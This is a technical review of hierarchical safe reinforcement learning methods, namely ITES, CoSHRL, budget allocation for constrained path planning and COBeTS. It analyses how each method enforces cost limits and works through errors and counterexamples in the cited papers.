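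The comparison with HRAC-LAG supports the same conclusion. Gorbov and colleagues built this baseline by adding a Lagrange multiplier to HRAC's manager, without the cost model or the world model. In the C-shaped maze, success rates were similar (0.89 to 0.93), but ITES had 42% fewer cost violations. Gorbov and colleagues attribute the difference to the two models, which they contrast with HRAC-LAG's noisy cost estimates.

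The cost critic can still be useful when λ is positive but has the wrong value. At any one decision, the cost already incurred is the same for every subgoal, so leaving it out does not change which subgoal has the lowest predicted cost. Gorbov and colleagues added the critic because, with the cost model alone, the manager sometimes chose a safe subgoal that lay behind an obstacle, and the worker then had to find a long way round. A critic that covers the whole route can penalise such a choice.

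It is less clear what kept costs down in Safety Gym. The manager's safety weight is only 10, while rewards are multiplied by 100, so the cost model's whole effect on a subgoal equals a tenth of a unit of reward. The worker's safety weight is 0.001, so being 0.001 closer to the subgoal for a single step would outweigh the worker's safety term.

In the C-shaped maze, safety terms at both levels worked better than terms at only one. But removing "high-level safety" seems to remove both the cost model's term and the multiplier, so this ablation cannot separate their effects. A second ablation, on PointGoal1, replaced the hierarchy with a flat policy that used only imagined safety and incurred much higher costs. Gorbov and colleagues attribute this to the flat policy's 10-step imagined horizon, which they could not extend without the world model diverging.

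The third ablation, also on PointGoal1, is the most relevant because it removes Q_c from the manager's objective. Gorbov and colleagues plot the learning curves but give no numbers for the difference. Even a large drop in cost with Q_c would show only that penalising predicted cost helps. To show that ITES enforces d, they would have to train it with several limits on the same task and check that the true cost follows them, but they report no such experiment.

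### Correcting the update

One correct version trains the cost critic without discounting and evaluates it only at the start of an episode:

λ ← [λ + η(E[Q_c(s₀, s_g, g)] − d)]₊,

where η is a step size and the expectation is over start states and the manager's first subgoals. In the example, the estimate is 50 and the violation is 25, as it should be. The critic has to stop at the time limit, and the manager's state has to include the time left.

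Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods which learn from stored experience can significantly underestimate cost and then fail to meet the constraint. ITES's manager also learns from stored experience, so its learned critic may make the same error.

Measuring the cost directly is safer. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adjusts the multiplier using sampled estimates of the policy's cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, which Gorbov and colleagues cite, uses the real undiscounted cost of each training episode, because a biased critic would otherwise distort both the policy's gradient and the multiplier. Li and colleagues average the cost over the ten most recent completed episodes and update the multiplier every 2,000 steps.

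ITES could adopt this with very little change. The limit d appears only in the multiplier update, so replacing Q_c there with the average cost of recent episodes would remove both errors without changing the manager's loss. The discounted critic would still give late costs too little weight when the manager compares subgoals, which could reduce reward. But λ would keep rising while the measured cost was above the limit.

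The other remedy is to put the remaining budget z in the manager's state. z starts at d and falls by the cost of each interval, and the update compares the undiscounted cost-to-go with z instead of d. In the example, z is 15 and the cost-to-go is 40 after ten intervals, so the excess is 25. After 30 intervals, z is −5 and the cost-to-go is 20, so the excess is still 25. It therefore no longer matters which decisions a batch contains. When runs differ in cost, averaging over decisions still gives the right answer in ITES, because episodes of fixed length all have the same number of decisions. Unlike HiLiTE's backward value function, which averages past cost over runs, z tracks the cost of the current run.

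The rule for updating the remaining budget has to match whether the limit is on discounted or undiscounted cost. With a discounted limit, a remaining budget z becomes (z − c)/γ after a cost c, since later costs count for less. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses this division by γ. With an undiscounted limit like ITES's, subtracting c is correct. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also keeps an undiscounted tally, which starts at minus the limit, so a value above zero means the limit has been violated.

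Adding z to the state does not enforce anything by itself, and the choice of penalty matters. Tetteh and Fleming tested four settings on PointGoal1 in which a penalty replaced the agent's reward once the budget ran out. This design comes from Sauté RL. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes that method's aim as "almost-sure constraint satisfaction", which is much stricter than a limit on expected cost. With stronger penalties, reward fell towards zero, and the tenth of episodes with the highest costs still averaged more than five times the limit.

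## CoSHRL and limits on the tail of the cost distribution

A limit on expected cost still allows a few runs with very high costs. An electric vehicle could satisfy such a limit and still occasionally run out of charge on a motorway. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) therefore introduces CoSHRL (Constrained Search with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning), which lets the designer limit the average cost of the worst runs. CoSHRL trains a worker to move between nearby states. Its manager is a search algorithm that finds a chain of waypoints to a distant goal, and only this search enforces the limit.

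CoSHRL looks for the shortest route whose conditional value at risk (CVaR) is at most d. CVaR is the mean cost of the worst α share of runs. At α = 0.1 it is the average over the tenth of runs with the highest costs, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary expected cost. Costs are undiscounted, so the estimates and the limit d are in the same units.

### A worker that ignores cost

The worker receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its waypoint, so it learns the shortest path and ignores cost. Once its policy is fixed, a second network learns how much cost that policy incurs between any two nearby states. The network outputs a probability for each of N possible total costs. After a step with a cost of 2, the learning target is the old distribution shifted up by 2, with any probability that would pass the highest total assigned to that total. If the totals run from 0 to 6, a trip with a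 cost of 9 counts as 6, so this truncation can only understate costs in the tail.

As in HiLiTE, the worker has no limit of its own. Giving it one would require dividing d among subgoals, which is difficult. In *Conditioning Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning on Flexible Constraints*, an earlier version of the paper, Lu, Varakantham and Sinha (2023) point out that the worker would also have to perform well under any limit it might receive, which they considered impractical with existing methods.

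### Growing a tree of waypoints

The search adapts Informed RRT*, a path planner that grows a tree of states outward from the start. Each iteration works as follows.

1. Sample a random state. Once the search has found a route to the goal, it samples only from an ellipsoid that could contain a shorter one.
2. Find the nearest waypoint in the tree and move from it towards the sample, up to a maximum distance. The end of this move is the candidate waypoint. The maximum is there because the worker's estimates are accurate only over short distances.
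3. Among the waypoints near the candidate, look for the parent that gives the shortest route from the start.
4. Check the cost of that route. Trace the parents back to the start, combine the cost distributions of all the segments and compute the CVaR of the total. If it exceeds d, reject the connection.
5. See whether the new waypoint offers nearby waypoints a shorter route that also passes the cost check. If so, make it their parent.
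6. If the new waypoint is in the goal region, record the route.

The search stops after a fixed number of iterations, and the worker then follows the waypoints in order.

Step 4 combines distributions by convolution. For example, to find the probability that two segments have a total cost of 10, it takes every pair of costs that adds up to 10, multiplies the two segments' probabilities for each pair, and sums the results. Costs are never negative, so a branch that exceeds the limit cannot come back under it, and the search can safely cut it.

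CoSHRL's project page (2024) shows how the CVaR limit rules out some paths. A new waypoint E is near both C and D, but going straight from C to E would push the CVaR over the limit, so the planner connects E to the tree through D. With later samples, it finds a better route to D that avoids C.

A more serious difficulty is that the search keeps only one parent for each waypoint, the one on the shortest valid route. Suppose a robot can reach a junction by a 10-step shortcut with a cost of 4 or a 20-step detour with no cost. The only path from the junction to the goal has a cost of 3, and the limit is 5. The robot should take the detour, for a total cost of 3. But the search keeps the shortcut and discards the detour, because the shortcut's cost so far is within the limit. It then rejects every connection to the goal, because the total cost would be 4 + 3 = 7.

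If the search finds the detour first, it may reach the goal before it finds the shortcut. Step 5 then switches the junction to the shortcut without rechecking the waypoints after the junction, and the route to the goal in the final tree costs 7, which violates the constraint. Using the route recorded in step 6 avoids this, but the search can no longer improve that route.

Lu and colleagues state a theorem that, given enough samples, the search converges to the shortest route within the limit. The junction seems to be a counterexample, at least for the pseudocode as printed. Keeping several partial routes per waypoint would help, but CVaR alone isn't enough to decide which ones to keep. At α = 0.1, a guaranteed cost of 5 has a lower CVaR than a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 6. Adding an independent one-in-ten chance of a cost of 10 to each raises the CVaRs to 15 and 10.6, which reverses the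 order.

### Why tail costs do not add up

Expected option costs add up whether or not the options' costs are related. For CVaR, the relationship matters. Take two options that each have a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and no cost otherwise. At α = 0.1, each has a CVaR of 10. The CVaR of the two together depends on how often both go wrong in the same run:

| When the costs occur | Distribution of the total | Expected total | CVaR of the total |
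|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 10 with probability 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Independently | 20 with probability 0.01, 10 with probability 0.18 | 2 | 11 |
| Always in the same run | 20 with probability 0.1 | 2 | 20 |

In the independent case, the worst tenth consists of the 1% of runs that cost 20 and another 9% that cost 10, so its average cost is (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 10)/0.1 = 11.

The sum of the separate CVaRs, here 20, is always an upper bound on the CVaR of the total cost. The first option's average cost over the worst tenth of combined runs cannot exceed its average over its own worst tenth, and the same holds for the second option. The sum equals the CVaR of the total only if the same runs are the worst for both options. A manager that added up CVaRs would therefore be safe but often too strict. With a limit of 12, it would reject the independent pair, which CoSHRL correctly accepts.

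These figures average exactly the worst tenth of outcomes. The formula that Lu and colleagues print instead averages all costs at or above the value at risk, which they define as the lowest cost that runs exceed with probability at most α. For one of these options the value at risk is 0, so the formula averages every run and gives 1 instead of 10. A manager using the formula would approve that option under a limit of 5.

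Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that such definitions agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps, as CoSHRL's learned distributions always do. They warn that the threshold version can make a combination look riskier than the sum of its parts. That happens here, since the formula gives 1 for each option and 10.5 for the independent pair. When describing their experiments, Lu and colleagues use the average of the worst α share, which does not have this problem.

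The CVaR of a plan can also change during the run. Under the limit of 12, the independent pair is acceptable at the start. If the first option then has a cost of 10, the CVaR of the total rises to 20, and a manager that checked again would find the plan over the limit. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) explains that applying a risk measure to a total cost generally leads to such inconsistencies, and that compounding one-step risk measures avoids them. Compounding would count the second option as a certain cost of 10 and then take the CVaR of the first option plus 10. The result is 20, so the manager would reject the plan at the start. CoSHRL avoids the conflict in practice by searching only once, before the run.

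### When segments are not independent

Convolution is correct only if the segments' costs are independent. In a Markov environment, they are independent if the worker always ends a segment in exactly the planned state, since nothing earlier can then affect the next segment. Independence can fail if a waypoint leaves out something relevant, such as the robot's speed, or if a hidden condition such as a wet floor lasts for the whole run. If the floor is wet in one run out of ten and both options then cost 10, the true CVaR is 20, but convolution still gives 11. The dependence would not affect a limit on expected cost, because the expected total is 2 either way.

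The worker may also miss its waypoint altogether. Lu and colleagues assume that it succeeds with high probability, perhaps after a few extra steps. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies mazes where this assumption fails badly. Some contain teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and the goal may be unreachable from one of those exits. A planner that learns from recorded runs can treat a few lucky outcomes as a reliable route. The paper's method places waypoints where outcomes diverge and considers all the places the agent might go next. It measures distance rather than cost, but CoSHRL would need a similar change to account for branches, because its cost check follows a single chain of waypoints.

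A designer could test for dependence by recording the cost of each segment over many runs of the same plan, then shuffling each segment's costs between runs. Shuffling leaves each segment's distribution unchanged but removes any dependence between segments. If the CVaR of the total cost is noticeably lower after shuffling, convolution is underestimating the tail.

### Changing the limit after training

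The limit d appears only in step 4 of the search. The worker's policy and its cost estimates are the same for every d, so a designer who changes the limit, or α, only has to run the search again. If the hazards move but the walls don't, the designer has to retrain the cost network but can keep the policy.

This flexibility depends on where the manager can place waypoints. The worker always takes the shortest path to the next waypoint, even through a hazard, so the manager can avoid the hazard only by placing waypoints around it. HiLiTE's manager could not do this when its subgoals were a fixed set of doors. CoSHRL samples waypoints throughout the space, but a narrow safe passage may need many closely spaced ones. CoSHRL also can't make the worker move more carefully between two given waypoints, such as by slowing down.

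Other recent methods adjust to new cost limits without a search. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy on recorded data and lets the designer set the limit when the policy is used. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains a single policy, then chooses target returns to suit each limit. With a limit of 20, its method was the only one compared that met the constraint on every task.

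### Experiments in mazes

Lu and colleagues compared CoSHRL with a single-level goal-reaching policy and with SoRB (Search on the Replay Buffer), which also searches over waypoints but ignores cost. In a maze without hazards, CoSHRL reached the goal in all 100 trials at each difficulty level, and its lead over SoRB grew with the distance to the goal.

A later experiment added two hazardous areas with a cost of 1 per step. CoSHRL reached the goal in nearly every trial under cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, and exceeded those limits in 4%, 6% and 6% of its runs, respectively. The single-level policy succeeded less than 20% of the time. Two constrained single-level methods, SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC, almost never reached the goal.

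In a third environment, the agent saw only first-person images of a clover-shaped labyrinth with a hazard in the middle. Under cost limits of 0, 4 and 8, CoSHRL succeeded in more than 95% of runs and exceeded the limit in 2%, 4% and 5% of runs, respectively. More than half the runs of SoRB and the single-level policy had a cost above 8. When the limit was 0, the 2% of CoSHRL runs with a positive cost put its average cost above 0, though perhaps only slightly.

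The main test of CVaR used the two-hazard maze with random costs. Each hazardous step had a cost of 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the limit was 10:

| Method | Mean cost | Mean of worst 90% | Mean of worst 50% | Mean of worst 10% | Runs over 10 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 7.90 | 8.47 | 10.20 | 14.67 | 16% | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 6.68 | 7.31 | 9.20 | 13.22 | 11% | 48.6 |
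| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 8.86 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |
| SoRB | 8.06 | 8.97 | 11.54 | 15.14 | 30.5% | 53.0 |

CoSHRL met its limit at α = 0.9 and α = 0.5 but exceeded it by about a fifth at α = 0.1, where the worst tenth of costs averaged 12.11. Lu and colleagues attribute this to rounding and truncation in the learned distributions. An exact calculation suggests that random costs alone were not responsible. If a plan crosses the hazard in a fixed number of steps, the worst tenth of costs averages 9.5 for six steps and 10.7 for seven, so the limit allows six at most. Six steps cannot cost more than 12, so some runs must have spent longer in the hazard. Either the search accepted plans that were too risky, which truncation would cause, or the worker did not follow the plan.

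The environment is also easy for convolution because it draws the cost of each step independently. Suppose instead that a hidden condition in each run gave every hazardous step the same cost, either 0, 1 or 2. Each step would have the same distribution as before, and CoSHRL would still estimate 9.5 for six steps. But a third of runs would cost 12, so the true CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 12.

### Later work on waypoint search

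Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also search over waypoints with learned distances and costs. They delete any segment whose expected cost is above a cut-off, but they don't limit the total cost of a route. With a cut-off of 2, a route of ten segments that each cost 1 would be allowed, although its total cost is 10.

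Unlike CoSHRL's worker, theirs learns to avoid costs. On the hardest single-robot problems in one simulated indoor scene, the average cost was 13.4 for an unconstrained policy, 12.4 for SoRB, 10.4 for the cautious worker alone and 9.6 for the cautious worker with the search. Most of the improvement in that scene came from the worker. However, the search uses cost estimates for the unconstrained policy, not for the cautious worker that carries out the plan. These estimates are probably too high, so the search may delete segments that the worker could cross safely. CoSHRL avoids this mismatch because it estimates costs for the policy it deploys.

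*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) sets a total risk budget that several robots share, instead of deleting risky segments. Under tighter budgets, the robots take longer, safer detours, much as CoSHRL does under lower limits.

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves a trained policy unchanged and directs it to the farthest waypoint within a set number of steps, so the agent can skip nearer ones. In CoSHRL, skipping waypoints could invalidate the cost check, since the worker might cross a hazard that the path through those waypoints avoids.

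How CoSHRL compares with these newer systems is still unclear. Feng and colleagues tested their method against SoRB but not CoSHRL, and the experiments in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* don't include CoSHRL either.

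## Dividing one budget among activities in hierarchical path planning

CoSHRL's cost check follows a single chain of waypoints, so it cannot cover a plan that branches, for example at a door that may turn out to be locked. Hong and Williams (2022) plan for such branches in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*. In their example, a robot has to leave a burning six-room building as quickly as possible. The hallways are always clear, but each door is locked with probability 0.1, and a robot that finds a locked door has to take a detour. The robot's expected total damage from the fire must stay within a limit d.

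The manager decides which door or hallway to head for next. Each trip from one landmark to another is an option, which Hong and Williams call an activity. The planner is given all the probabilities and costs but must still compute a policy for each activity. Damage is undiscounted, so it is in the same units as the limit.

### How a shared limit couples the activities

Under the limit, a safer route through one room leaves more of the budget for a shortcut through another, so the best route through each room depends on the routes through all the others. Without the limit, the planner could find the fastest policy for each activity separately and then combine them with the manager.

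The constraint weights each activity's damage by how likely the activity is to run:

Σ_E L(E) g(E) ≤ d.

Here L(E) is the probability that activity E runs under the manager's policy, and g(E) is its expected damage if it runs. This is the cost constraint from the earlier linear programme, without discounting. If an activity could run several times, L(E) would be its expected number of runs.

For example, suppose the limit on total expected damage is 1. The first activity always runs, and the second runs only when a door is locked, which happens with probability 0.1. If their expected damages when they run are 0.8 and 2.0, the total is 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.0, which satisfies the limit. If both are 1, the total is 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1, which exceeds it. Capping each activity's expected damage at 1 would reject the first pair and accept the second, even though only the first satisfies the limit.

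The first pair is safe only on average. In the tenth of runs where the door is locked, the expected damage is 2.8.

### A rule for splitting the budget

The same idea works for any set of options. Give each state s a budget b(s) ≥ 0 for all costs from there on, and let the manager choose option o in s only if

b(s) ≥ C_o(s) + Σ_s' P_o(s'|s) b(s').

The rule replaces the true costs-to-go in the manager's cost equation with budgets. The budget at s must cover the option's own expected cost plus the average budget the manager passes on. In the example, the second activity starts with a budget of 2 and the goal has a budget of 0, so the start needs a budget of 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

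If every choice follows the rule and costs are never negative, the expected cost from s is at most b(s). The proof is by induction on the number of options. Let V_n(s) be the expected cost of the first n options from s.

1. With no options, V_0(s) = 0, which is at most b(s).
2. Suppose V_n(s') ≤ b(s') in every state s'. Then V_{n+1}(s) = C_o(s) + Σ P_o(s'|s) V_n(s') ≤ C_o(s) + Σ P_o(s'|s) b(s') ≤ b(s).
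3. So V_n(s) ≤ b(s) for every n. Since costs are never negative, V_n(s) rises towards the full expected cost as n grows, and that cost is at most b(s) too.

If b is at most d at the start, the composed policy meets the limit. The proof also covers discounted costs, because P_o already contains the factor γ^τ. If the manager randomises, the rule must hold on average over its choices. The rule excludes no policy that meets the limit, since setting b equal to the policy's true cost-to-go satisfies it with equality.

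For single-step actions, this condition underlies the Lyapunov methods mentioned earlier. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use it to turn a limit on the whole run's cost into a linear constraint at each state. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) explains that their method starts from a policy known to be safe. The budget at each state is that policy's expected cost from there on, plus an allowance for each later step that is as large as the limit at the start permits.

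The rule doesn't specify how to divide the budget among an option's possible end states. The obvious method, subtracting the cost so far from the budget in every end state, fails because it can let the expected total cost exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 2 and walking to a door costs 1. With probability 0.9 the door is open and the robot can finish at no further cost. Otherwise it is locked, and getting out costs at least 5. The method leaves a budget of 1 in both cases. If the robot uses that 1 behind the open door and incurs the unavoidable 5 at the locked one, its expected total cost is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.4.

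*Beyond Hard Constraints* avoids this by first reserving the lowest achievable cost for each next state. Here the reserves are 0 and 5, so the lowest expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, which leaves a surplus of 0.5. Adding that surplus to each reserve gives the end states budgets of 0.5 and 5.5, and the expected total is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 2, the full budget. Giving both states the same surplus is safe but not always best, because extra budget may save more time behind one door than behind the other.

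### The duality gap for deterministic policies

Finding the best division is harder. Suppose the two activities from the earlier example have these routes:

| Activity | Probability of running | Route | Steps | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | Far from the fire | 20 | 0 |
| First | 1 | Near the fire | 14 | 0.8 |
| First | 1 | Through the fire | 13 | 1 |
| Second | 0.1 | Far from the fire | 40 | 0 |
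| Second | 0.1 | Through the fire | 20 | 2 |

With a damage limit of 1, a single multiplier is enough to find the best plan. If each unit of damage counts as 6 steps, the first activity's routes total 20, 18.8 and 19 steps, so it goes near the fire. The second activity's routes total 40 and 32, so it goes through the fire. The same multiplier applies to both activities, however likely each is to run, because the probability of running scales time and damage equally. The plan takes 14 + 0.1 × 20 = 16 steps on average, and its average damage is exactly 1.

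If the damage limit drops to 0.9, the best deterministic plan sends the first activity near the fire and the second far from it, which takes 18 steps with a damage of 0.8. No multiplier selects this plan, because the second activity avoids the fire only at multipliers above 10, and the first already avoids it at any multiplier above 7.5. Multipliers below 7.5 produce plans with a damage of at least 1.0, which exceeds the limit. Those above 7.5 keep the damage to at most 0.2, but the plans take at least 22 steps.

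A manager that could randomise would send the first activity near the fire 87.5% of the time and always send the second through it. This would take 16.75 steps on average, which is also the best bound that multipliers can give. The duality gap for deterministic policies is therefore 1.25 steps. Randomised policies have no gap, as the earlier section on multipliers explained, because they can average the costs and step counts of deterministic ones.

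Hong and Williams accept the gap because they consider deterministic policies more explainable and reliable in applications such as aircraft operations. Schmalz and Trevizan show that the gap can be large in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. Their example has three ways to travel and limits on both fuel and time. The best randomised policy has an expected monetary cost of 2.6, while the only deterministic choice within both limits costs 7. However, the randomised policy mixes one option that breaks the time limit with another that breaks the fuel limit, so every trip breaks one of the limits.

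Finding the best deterministic policy exactly is NP-hard. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, approximates it efficiently by dividing a reward requirement, rather than the cost budget, among the next states. The requirement at each state is the minimum reward the agent still has to earn, and the planner minimises the cost of earning it. Even one such division can be as hard as a knapsack problem, so the method rounds the requirements.

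*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the gap is also zero without randomisation in continuous spaces, assuming, roughly, that no single state has positive probability. The rooms in the evacuation problem are grids, so this result does not apply there.

### Searching over allocations

Once every activity has a budget, the planner can solve the activities separately again. Hong and Williams therefore use branch and bound to search over the budgets. The search starts with a box of possible allocations, in which each activity's budget ranges from 0 to d/p, where d is the limit and p is the activity's smallest probability of running. In the example, with d = 0.9, the ranges are 0 to 0.9 and 0 to 9.

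For each box, the planner computes two numbers:

- The lower bound is optimistic. It finds the fastest policy for each activity within its range but charges the manager only the bottom of the range.
- The upper bound uses the actual damage of the policies found. If the manager can combine them within d, the result is a plan ready for use. Otherwise the upper bound is infinite.

The planner then splits the box with the smallest lower bound in half along its longest side and repeats. It stops when the best plan found is close enough to the smallest lower bound.

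In the example, the first box has a lower bound of 16 steps, but the corresponding plan's damage of 1.0 exceeds the limit. After three splits, one box limits the second activity's damage to 1.125, and the planner finds the 18-step plan. After six more splits, the planner has shown that no faster plan stays within the limit. By then, the box that still contains the 16-step plan has a damage of at least 0.7875 + 0.1 × 1.96875 = 0.984, so the planner can rule it out.

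If the model is right, every plan the search returns meets the limit in expectation, even when the search stops early, but the plan may not be optimal. Each activity with a budget is a constrained problem with its own duality gap, and the planner solves it in two stages. The first stage finds the best Lagrange multiplier, and the second lists policies in order of Lagrangian cost until no remaining policy could beat the best one found. Hong and Williams prove that the search converges to the optimum if the second stage always runs to completion when computing lower bounds.

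The proof relies on there being finitely many deterministic policies, so a small enough box contains at most one relevant allocation. The printed version uses the largest error that leaves some policy's feasibility unchanged, but it should use the smallest. This is easy to fix because the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive.

Completing the second stage can take a very long time, since there are far more policies than states. Schmalz and Trevizan tested Hong and Williams's two-stage method on its own. With a single fuel limit, it solved 26 to 30 of the 30 instances of each search-and-rescue problem. On printing problems whose cost and failure limits are hard to satisfy together, it solved none, while a newer method solved at least 25 of 30. With one limit, a high enough multiplier always leads to a feasible policy if one exists, but with several limits there may be no such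 multiplier.

### The evacuation experiment

Hong and Williams tested their search on the six-room building. A move succeeds with probability 0.85 and otherwise goes 90 degrees to one side. Entering a hazardous cell causes 50 units of damage. The baseline merged all the rooms into one grid with 18,644 states and solved a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

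The hierarchical planner skipped the second stage for every activity, so the optimality theorem does not cover these results. The table shows how long it took to find its first feasible plan, and how far it was from the baseline's optimum:

| Damage limit | Optimal evacuation time | Baseline run time (s) | First feasible plan (s) | Its gap | Gap after half the baseline's run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
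| 0.01 | 145.71 | 404.95 | 25.77 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 145.64 | 203.35 | 24.27 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 145.11 | 211.27 | 39.20 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 144.70 | 127.31 | 21.95 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 143.48 | 143.48 | 21.85 | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| 8 | 142.68 | 135.75 | 21.56 | 1.74% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 142.18 | 336.44 | 21.88 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The baseline's reported run time at a limit of 5 is probably a misprint, because it is identical to the optimal evacuation time. Hong and Williams also state in the text that the worst gap after a fifth of the baseline's run time is 1.19%, but their results include a gap of 1.74% at a limit of 8.

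The planner found a safe plan 5 to 16 times sooner than the baseline finished. This comparison somewhat favours the planner, because the baseline's time includes proving its plan optimal, and Hong and Williams do not report when the baseline first found a feasible plan.

The experiment is good evidence that the method finds safe plans quickly, but weaker evidence that it divides a generous budget well. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 10 shortens the optimal evacuation by only 2.4%, so even a small gap of 1.74% is most of what a good allocation could gain. The first plans at limits of 1, 2, 5 and 8 all take about 145.2 steps, which suggests that they are the same plan. At a limit of 5, the planner had still not found a plan that used the extra budget after half the baseline's run time.

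### Alternatives to searching over budgets

The search would be unnecessary if extra budget always had diminishing returns. Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation Using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it does for the optimal values in their model, which divides one budget among many independent processes, such as those in online advertising. A greedy algorithm therefore finds the best allocation. The evacuation activities lack this property because their routes are deterministic, so the time saved rises in jumps as the budget grows.

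*CHiPS*, by Hentges, Budd and colleagues, plans each part of a mission once and keeps every policy that offers a distinct trade-off between cost and reward, and the manager then chooses among these policies. In the fire example, it would compare the six pairs of routes directly, with no budgets to search over. The manager's predicted costs and rewards are exact for the composed policy. On synthetic underwater missions with 15 locations, planning took 51 to 77 seconds, compared with 1,736 to 2,309 for a non-hierarchical planner, and the trade-offs were 98% to 99% as good on the paper's measure. The remaining loss comes from having to finish one cluster of locations before servicing the next.

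Other systems learn the allocation. Wang and colleagues train a policy to pick a subgoal's budget from the remaining budget, using values from their tree search as training targets. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025), the manager chooses what fraction of the budget to spend, and the worker uses a knapsack step to select maintenance work that fits within that amount. This method suits costs known in advance, such as the price of a repair. Fire damage is random, so a planner can control only its expected value.

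In *Planning using hierarchical constrained Markov decision processes*, Feyzabadi and Carpin (2017) solve a coarse problem first. They group neighbouring states with similar costs into clusters and use simulation to estimate the cost of moving between clusters. A linear programme then finds the best policy over clusters, and the robot solves a small local problem each time it enters a new cluster. In their tests, the robot minimises risk under a limit on path length.

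If the coarse problem has no solution, the planner raises every limit by 10% and tries again, so the final limits may be higher than the original ones. The theorems guarantee that, as the number of simulations grows, the clusters preserve the routes to the goal and the coarse problem eventually becomes solvable, but they don't guarantee that the robot's path meets the original limit.

The local problems are a second weak point. The coarse model estimates path length from the shortest route across each cluster, but the local planner may take a longer route to avoid risk. The local planner receives a start state and the border to reach, but no share of the limit. The splitting rule would require a budget for each crossing and for what follows it.

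On 12 problems on a terrain map, the hierarchical planner took between 1 and 12 seconds, compared with between 43 and 1,303 seconds for the non-hierarchical one. In some cases the hierarchical planner's routes had a lower risk than the constrained optimum, which Feyzabadi and Carpin attribute to the raised limits on path length.

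## COBeTS and renewing the budget at each option choice

Jamgochian and colleagues introduced COBeTS (Constrained Options Belief Tree Search) in 2023. Whenever an option ends, COBeTS makes all that remains of the limit available to the next one, whereas Hong and Williams divide the limit among activities before the run begins. Jamgochian and colleagues prove that the whole policy meets the limit if every option keeps to the budget it receives. However, their proof counts the cost of all later options as part of each option's cost, so the assumption already contains the conclusion. If each option only has to keep its own expected cost within its budget, the total can exceed the limit by any factor.

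### Searching over beliefs

COBeTS is for robots that cannot observe their own state, such as a robot vacuum that has only a bump sensor and does not know where in the room it is. The robot keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible states, and updates it after each observation. The belief summarizes everything the robot has observed, so the manager can treat it as the state, which makes the problem a constrained SMDP over beliefs. COBeTS represents each belief as a set of sampled states.

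The designer writes the options by hand, and COBeTS chooses among them during the run. For each choice, it simulates many possible futures from the current belief.

1. Choose the option with the highest estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, plus a bonus for options that the search has seldom tried.
2. Simulate the option to its end and add up its costs, counting a cost i steps after the start at γ^i.
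3. Update the remaining budget and continue from the new belief with another option, until the simulation reaches its maximum depth.
4. Work back up the tree. Each option's cost estimate is the cost of the option itself plus γ^τ times the cost of what followed.
5. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(Q_C − z)). Q_C is the estimated cost-to-go of the option that now looks best at the root of the tree, z is the remaining budget and α is a step size.

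When the simulations end, COBeTS returns the option with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost-to-go is at most z. Step 5 compares the cost-to-go with what remains of the limit, so it accounts for past costs, unlike the update in ITES.

Options make the tree much smaller. If each step has 10 branches, a tree 20 steps deep has 10²⁰ leaves. If each option lasts five steps and each choice has 10 branches, the tree has 10⁴ leaves. Even with 90 branches per choice, it has only about 66 million.

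### Rescaling what is left

Let G be the discounted cost that the robot has accrued by time t. The remaining budget is

z = (d − G)/γ^t.

This applies the earlier single-step rule, (z − c)/γ, to all t steps at once. Suppose the limit is 1, γ is 0.95, and the first option lasts 10 steps, with a cost of 0.5 three steps after it starts. The discounted cost is 0.5 × 0.857 = 0.429, so the next option's budget is 0.571/0.599 = 0.954. If the first option had cost nothing, the next option's budget would be 1/0.599 = 1.67.

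During the run itself, COBeTS makes the same calculation one step at a time:

z ← max(0, (z − C(b, a))/γ),

where C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a under the current belief b. The two calculations agree until the budget reaches zero. After that it stays at zero, since costs are never negative.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee uses Q_C(b, o), the expected discounted cost of starting option o in belief b and following the policy from then on.

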